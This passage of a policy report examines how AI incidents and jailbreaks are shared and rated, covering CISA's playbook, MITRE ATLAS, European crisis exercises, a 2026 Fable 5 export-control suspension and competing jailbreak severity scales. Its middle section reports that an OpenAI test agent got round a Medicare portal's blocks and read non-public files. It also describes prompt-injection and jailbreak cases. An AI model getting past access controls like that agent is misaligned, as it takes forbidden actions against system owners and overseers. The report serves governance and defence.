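Companies also want legal protection before they describe their own failures to a government. The playbook relies mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows companies to share signs of an attack, and defences against it, with one another and with the government. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat. It also exempts what they send to the government from public-records requests and limits how regulators may use that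 information.

Suppose a firm that sells an AI assistant to hospitals finds that a planted document made the assistant send patients' files to a stranger. The firm writes a report that describes the document and the internet address that received the files, removes the patients' details, marks the report amber and sends it to CISA. Analysts there can check whether anyone else has reported the same address and ask other agencies what they know about the attacker. With the firm's consent, CISA can then send other hospitals a warning, marked green, that does not name the firm.

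The procedure suits this case because somebody stole data. The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised threat to the secrecy, correctness or availability of a system or its data, which is close to how security teams define any other incident. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions fits that definition badly, because the system keeps running and no data leaks.

The 2015 Act may leave the same gap. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms of use, and a lawyer could argue that many jailbreaks fall under this exclusion. A developer could not be sure that the Act would protect it if it warned a rival about such a jailbreak. This uncertainty matters most for jailbreaks that are dangerous only because of what the model says.

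### A catalogue of attacks on AI

MITRE ATLAS comes closer to a library of attacks. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, and grouped and numbered the techniques in the same way. They include corrupting training data, model extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaking. ATLAS also lists countermeasures and describes real cases, including that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users fed Tay abuse until it began posting abuse of its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

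Some of the cases in ATLAS are demonstrations by researchers, so an entry does not prove that criminals use the method. The entries are also general. A developer can read that jailbreaking exists and consider whether it has any defence, but cannot run the entry against its model the way Gray Swan could run the attacks it had collected. This lack of detail also makes the catalogue fairly safe to publish.

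ATLAS and the playbook work best together. If the hospital supplier includes the ATLAS number for prompt injection in its report, analysts can quickly match the report with similar ones. Neither ATLAS nor the playbook gives another developer the text of the planted instructions, so the supplier would have to send that separately and trust the recipient to keep it safe.

### The playbook since 2025

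CISA promised regular updates to its playbook but does not appear to have published a revised edition or described any incident that companies handled with the playbook's help. Companies may have used it confidentially, though there is no public evidence that it has shortened a response or helped a warning reach someone who would otherwise have missed it.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a permanent AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was to lead it and share intelligence about threats to AI security among critical infrastructure operators. Banks, electricity companies and other industries have had similar centers for years. The AI center does not appear to have opened under that name, and it is unclear what became of the plan.

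The nearest equivalent is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced on 14 July 2026. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes a senior official who said it would stop participants from wasting resources by "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities". Engineers from industry and government would check the reported flaws, decide which were most urgent, and fix them. The White House would not say which companies had joined, though Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they include developers of open-source AI models.

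Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in software. Flaws in an AI model's behaviour appear to fall outside its purpose, so it does little for a company that has discovered a jailbreak. Like the planned center, it brings AI developers together with banks and utilities. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that participation is voluntary, that CISA manages the clearinghouse with the Treasury and the Department of War, and that Gold Eagle discloses flaws through CERT/CC's VINCE platform. FLARE-AI's reports also go to VINCE, so reports of AI misbehaviour may get less attention as the number of ordinary bug reports grows.

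CISA's position has become less certain. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report in which the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for CISA to lead the defence of AI companies, models and data centres against cyberattacks. Designation as critical infrastructure would give those companies federal help, often free, including threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead. By November the White House had an AI task force that promised to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously*, reports that public discussion of the task force had left CISA out, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure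 operators without the agency.

The legal protection behind the playbook was also temporary. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reports that a law approved in September 2026 set the 2015 Act to expire on 11 December. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted no rule. Company lawyers will hesitate to approve a voluntary report if they cannot tell whether the protection will last another month.

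### European officials in a simulated crisis

The American exercises brought together security specialists. RAND Europe, a research organisation, instead tested the senior officials who would have to advise on or take political decisions. It ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with UK AISI and the Canadian AI institute Mila. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

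In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers. In the first of two rounds, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second round, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download this model, so any influence the players had over the first company was no use against it.

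The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine problem for the security agencies. They concluded that governments should agree in advance which events trigger an emergency response. National agencies lacked up-to-date information on how exposed hospitals, power grids and government systems were, so nobody could say which needed help first.

The players depended heavily on FlowGPT's developer. They could not reliably measure the model's abilities themselves, so they had to use the company's own risk assessments, which it supplied voluntarily and had reason to make reassuring. During the crisis, they knew only what the developer chose to tell them. The officials wanted independent technical staff and an agreed way for developers to share information with government. Public money could help secure such an agreement, because a government that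 funds a developer or buys its products can make sharing information a condition.

The scenario partly produced this result, because the designers decided what the players could find out for themselves. UK AISI, which helped develop the exercises, is also the kind of independent evaluator that the participants wanted more of. But the dependence also exists outside the exercise. UK AISI went without Claude Mythos 5.1 for weeks while Anthropic and the US government decided who could have it.

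The officials also faced the question of how widely to share a warning, on which CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree. Some options limited threat intelligence to a small group of trusted countries, while others shared it broadly, even with possible adversaries. A small group is less likely to leak, but countries outside it don't get the warning, and criminals who use a model against German hospitals can just as easily use it against theirs. Negotiations between governments moved too slowly to help during the simulated crisis, so participants wanted international arrangements that could start at once.

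Technical response teams have held drills with a much wider group of participants. TWCERT/CC (2025), Taiwan's national coordination centre, describes a drill on 29 July 2025 themed "When Ransomware Meets Generative AI". It involved 24 teams from 18 Asia-Pacific economies, including mainland China and Taiwan, and three from outside the region. The teams tested their procedures on simulated cases, such as malicious code that a generative AI system had produced unintentionally.

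### Sharing among the developers

AI developers can also warn one another directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that all its member companies had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a developer's systems, and new model abilities that could endanger public safety or national security. The agreement clearly covers a jailbreak that draws out weapon instructions, a case that fits CISA's playbook badly.

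The agreement covers only the Forum's members. A start-up with its own model, or a hospital that uses a member's chatbot, learns of a shared weakness only if someone passes the warning on. Members also have commercial reasons to withhold details that would reveal how their filters work, and competition law gives them a reason to share only safety and security information. A member that receives a report must still decide how serious it is, and the Forum has a separate severity framework for this.

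Very little is known about how much members use the agreement. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors, but outsiders would have difficulty seeing confidential exchanges. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for usage figures. The Forum could easily meet this request by publishing the number of reports, and how many led another member to change its safeguards, without describing any attack.

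### An intrusion reported as a bug

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal's blocks kept telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them.

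The agent read non-public files, including internal file names and aggregate statistics. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patients' records, and ministers called the impact minor. The flaw was serious because, as in the React case, an outsider without an account could make the server carry out instructions.

Almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November, record what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from them:

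| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
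| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the agency what it had found. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI had found the incident while searching through billions of test and training runs, and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the flaw, and the agency, unlike a vendor during an embargo, did not know there was anything to repair.

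OpenAI then followed the usual steps for reporting a bug. It wrote to Services Australia's public address for security tips, described the flaw, and offered evidence and a briefing. Those steps would have been appropriate for an outside researcher who had noticed the flaw, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and joined the ordinary queue of tips, where nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable.

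The government was also slow. Staff began validating the report only after the weekend. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, heard of it on the fifth day. An adviser to the responsible minister later asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency had not, because staff were focused on checking the report and containing the damage. Something similar happened in RAND's exercises, where officials had no agreed threshold for treating an AI incident as more than routine.

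Staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. CERT/CC and Project Zero settle publication terms at the start of a case or state them in a standing policy, but the agency raised the question eight days after the email arrived.

Unlike RAND's players, the agency had the portal's logs, and it used them to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI described. But the logs didn't help until OpenAI reported the intrusion, because nobody had noticed it. Neither CISA's published descriptions of its exercises nor RAND's scenario involves an intrusion by a developer's own agent. In that situation the developer is the finder, the party responsible for the intrusion and the main witness, so it has reasons both to report and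 to delay.

### From voluntary to compulsory reports

Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI do vládního* reports that companies had been free to decide whether to disclose incidents of this kind, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. A common duty would disadvantage each company less than volunteering alone, because its rivals would have to disclose their failures too.

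In November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that developers will have to disclose breaches and other harms caused by AI within a fixed time, and that a new regulator will be able to impose penalties and evaluate models itself. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. National standards, due by the end of 2026, are to specify how a company must notify the government, which should prevent another warning from going to a general inbox. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

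Australia's government had not yet said how long companies would have to report an incident. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke argued for speed, saying the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. But a deadline of a day or two would force developers to report incidents before they understood them, and officials would receive more false alarms. Australia could ease this problem by asking for a short first warning and a full account later. In the Medicare case, a two-line message in August would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline.

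## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and shared severity scales for jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a reported jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for comparing their views. The government restricted two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Anthropic and an industry association have since proposed severity scales that would let people describe future cases in the same terms.

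### From launch to suspension and back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to a notice the company wrote for its models (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Mythos 5 is highly capable at hacking. Fable 5 is a version for the general public, with filters meant to block dangerous requests.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order cited national security authorities, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

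The government did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order was an export control, a legal tool for keeping sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and told companies to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality. The tool suited the problem poorly because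 it did not require Anthropic to fix anything, and an American criminal could have kept using the models if the company had been able to separate its customers by nationality. But it worked within hours, and the government had no procedure designed for jailbreaks.

After talks with Anthropic, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to a limited group of American organisations, which GovConWire describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

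### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The dates and the order are well documented, but the severity of the jailbreak is not. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published during the suspension, summarizes what each side had said. Within days of the launch, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

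Officials had reasons to move fast. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, adds that CISA had cut the deadline for government offices to deal with serious network flaws to three days, citing threats from AI. If officials believed that anyone could turn a newly released model against unrepaired systems, waiting for complete proof would also have been risky. They also had a good reason to keep the method from the public, but an embargo normally gives the details to whoever has to make the repair, and Anthropic says the letter did not.

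Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. More detail came out when the models returned. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. Anthropic described the episode as a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

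The company had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, and no outside body appears to have published a replication of its comparison. The government does not appear to have published its evidence either. CAISI did independently confirm that a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the repair works, but it does not show how dangerous the technique had been.

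The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if it opens up the wrong task, so calling it narrow does not address an official's worry about exploits. In July, after the dispute, Anthropic published a list of uses that puts writing exploits among the "high-risk dual use" activities Fable 5's classifiers should block, although security professionals do such work every day. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic often blocks, but only as a safety margin. By these standards, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was of little concern if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right. The one piece of exploit code was a genuine failure, though possibly a minor one.

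Evidence from other testers does not settle the matter. CNAS, citing Fable 5's model card, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from Gleave's organisation, reports that 1,500 attacks assembled from publicly documented techniques produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, at a cost of more than $14,200. The same search found one for xAI's Grok 4.5 for about $58. The UK AISI and FAR.AI results can both be true, because Fable 5 seems to resist people who combine known tricks much better than it resists one of the best teams in the world, and FAR.AI probably tested it after Anthropic had improved the filters.

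"Universal" also has more than one meaning in this debate. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single domain, such as cybersecurity. CNAS uses the word for a jailbreak whose text works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. A jailbreak that unlocked nearly every kind of hacking and nothing else would clearly meet FAR.AI's definition, but two people using CNAS's description could disagree about whether it is universal.

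### A channel without payment or an NDA

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, but the programme doesn't pay for submissions. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to any other developer whose models it affects.

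These terms are close to ordinary CVD, whereas Anthropic's biological bounty pays finders but lets the company forbid publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risk, because the suspension gave Anthropic an urgent reason to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks. The timing supports their explanation. Anthropic could reply that answers about biology stay dangerous for longer, while network operators can sometimes repair the software that a cyber jailbreak exposes. That would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not the jailbreak's existence.

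Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline in the new programme. Without one, a company could delay publication by repeatedly asking for more time, without ever refusing it, as software vendors did before Project Zero. The programme also covers only one subject and, at launch, one model.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Early access could prevent a repeat of June by letting officials learn of a weakness before the public can use the model.

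### Anthropic's draft scale

Developers need to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how hard the remaining gaps are to find. A company can still make jailbreaks rare and hard to find, but it must then decide which of the ones discovered deserve an emergency response.

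Anthropic's answer is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, an early draft that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. An assessor grades a jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
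- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. But if capability gain is zero, the assessor assigns CJS-0 without scoring the other three factors.

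Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the model has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. The last reason would have been useful for ChatGPT Agent, where CAISI found two software flaws that became serious only when combined with agent hijacking.

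Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. The same behaviour today rates CJS-0, because scanners already detect the flaw and attackers gain no added capability.

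A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability, while one posted online gets the maximum score. This reflects the danger correctly, since fewer people can use a secret technique, but it also gives a responsible finder a lower grade than a careless one for the same discovery. A company that based rewards or repair times on the final severity level would encourage people to publish. It could avoid this by grading each report as if the technique were already public.

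### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the framework.

The Forum scores each of its four measures from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up a jailbreak's severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Adding the two parts gives a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't rate highly however easy it is to use. The Forum stresses that a zero means the company should handle the jailbreak under its usual policies, not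 that the jailbreak is harmless.

CNAS had proposed another set of measures in June, for use by the government. The three overlap as follows:

| What an assessor considers | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak lets an attacker do | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate measure |
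| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it holds up in long exchanges and agent work | No separate measure | No separate measure | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition to a severity scale because a jailbreak that works for one answer may give an attacker a paragraph of advice, but one that lasts through hours of agent work could let the agent carry out much of an attack.

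The Forum's framework covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, as Business Standard notes, and so does Anthropic's draft. Neither can grade a jailbreak that draws out instructions for a biological weapon, the kind that worries many testers most. Extending them would be difficult because nobody can safely test whether a model's biological advice works better than a textbook, whereas an assessor can measure capability gain in hacking by running public tools against the same software. Specialists would have to judge the biological advice, and their reasons might be too dangerous to publish.

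The scales also don't score how many companies a jailbreak affects. *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier scoring system from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, that rates a technique higher if it breaks more models from more vendors. A coordinator would need that information first, to know whom to warn.

The Forum invited comments on its framework until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

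### Scoring two invented jailbreaks

Suppose specialists find two jailbreaks after long, expensive searches and report both privately. The table describes the jailbreaks and scores them on the Forum's four measures.

| | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One kind of flaw in one program | Almost any hacking task |
| Reliability | Works once in 20 tries | Works nine times in ten |
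| Skill needed | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can use it |
| Harm enabled | Finds a flaw that existing tools miss | Everything the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability gain | 2 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 12 | 2 | 9 |

The universal jailbreak is plainly worse, and if somebody posts it online its total rises to 12. The narrow one is harder to rate. Its capability gain of 2 is a judgement, and another assessor might choose 1 or 3. If the program runs on millions of computers, a single success could do great damage, yet the total stays near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic's draft lets the assessor raise the level in such cases.

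Neither scale scores reliability by itself. Under Anthropic's draft it counts mainly through the human effort involved, since an attacker who has to retry many times scores lower. In 60 tries, the narrow jailbreak would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent.

Making 60 attempts is hard work for an expert who has to guide each one. If a program could make them overnight, the low success rate would offer almost no protection, and the jailbreak should score higher for ease of use.

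If another company released a model that performed all the same hacking tasks for anyone who asked, the universal jailbreak would no longer give attackers anything new. Its capability gain would fall to zero, and Anthropic's scale would rate it CJS-0. That rating makes sense for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it could mislead a government, because the score would fall while the danger to networks grew.

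The same rule could let two companies whose models share a weakness each argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers can already use the other model. FAR.AI's results make this a practical concern, since anyone refused by Fable 5 could have turned to a rival model whose safeguards cost under $300 to break. A shared standard should therefore specify whether a jailbroken rival model counts as a tool attackers already have.

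### What happened to software severity scores

The industry has used CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws, for nearly two decades, and that experience shows how people misuse a severity scale. The score leaves out whether criminals are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, yet for years the US government and many companies used it to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random.

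Security teams responded by adding other information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, its third version let organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure that gives more weight to circumstances.

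A jailbreak score could go wrong in the same way. If a law or a contract required action at CJS-3, companies would have a reason to argue that their findings were only CJS-2, and might neglect lower-rated jailbreaks that criminals were actually using. The score also doesn't account for where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Resilient Cyber expects that customers will have to adjust for this themselves, and doubts that most will, given their record with CVSS.

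An equivalent of EPSS would be harder to build for jailbreaks. Security firms can observe attacks on software, but evidence of jailbreak use is mostly in the developer's own conversation logs. Developers would have to share how often they see each technique, which would probably be easier than sharing the prompts.

### Who does the grading

Companies still grade their own failures under a common scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, and it meets part of their demand for published rubrics. But it does not resolve their objection that developers have a reputational reason to understate severity. Under Anthropic's rule, assessors may raise a calculated level but not lower it. This limits understatement, but a company can still choose low scores at the start, and a zero for capability gain ends the assessment.

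Anthropic's own case shows how much depends on that one score. The company said that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. If so, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic later proposed. The rule is reasonable, as the Log4Shell example shows, and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the problem, is one of the partners in the draft. Even so, Anthropic wrote a rule under which its own tests would have settled the argument in its favour.

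Resilient Cyber compares this to software makers maintaining the scoring system for their own flaws. It would prefer an outside body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives in it, alongside NIST and the National Security Agency, so the change would dilute the companies' influence without excluding them. The author most fears that every developer and regulator will adopt a different scale, and the measures proposed since June suggest this has already begun.

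CNAS proposes giving this work to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and authorise disclosure. Developers would no longer grade attacks on their own models, and the testing would identify jailbreaks that affect several companies. However, finders would need official permission to publish, which CERT/CC has never required. The government was also a party to the Fable 5 dispute, and may not look neutral to a company whose product it has just restricted. CAISI would need more staff and money, as well as the freedom to publish findings that embarrassed the government or the developer.

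A scale can only organise evidence that the parties already share, whoever is responsible for it. In June the government had a report from a partner it trusted, while Anthropic says it had only a verbal description. If both had filled in the CJS form on 12 June, they would probably have scored capability gain differently, with no way to decide which score was right. An independent tester would have had to run the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and the same tasks on weaker models to settle the question. CAISI tested the repair in this way before the controls were lifted, but it does not appear to have published a test of the original claim.
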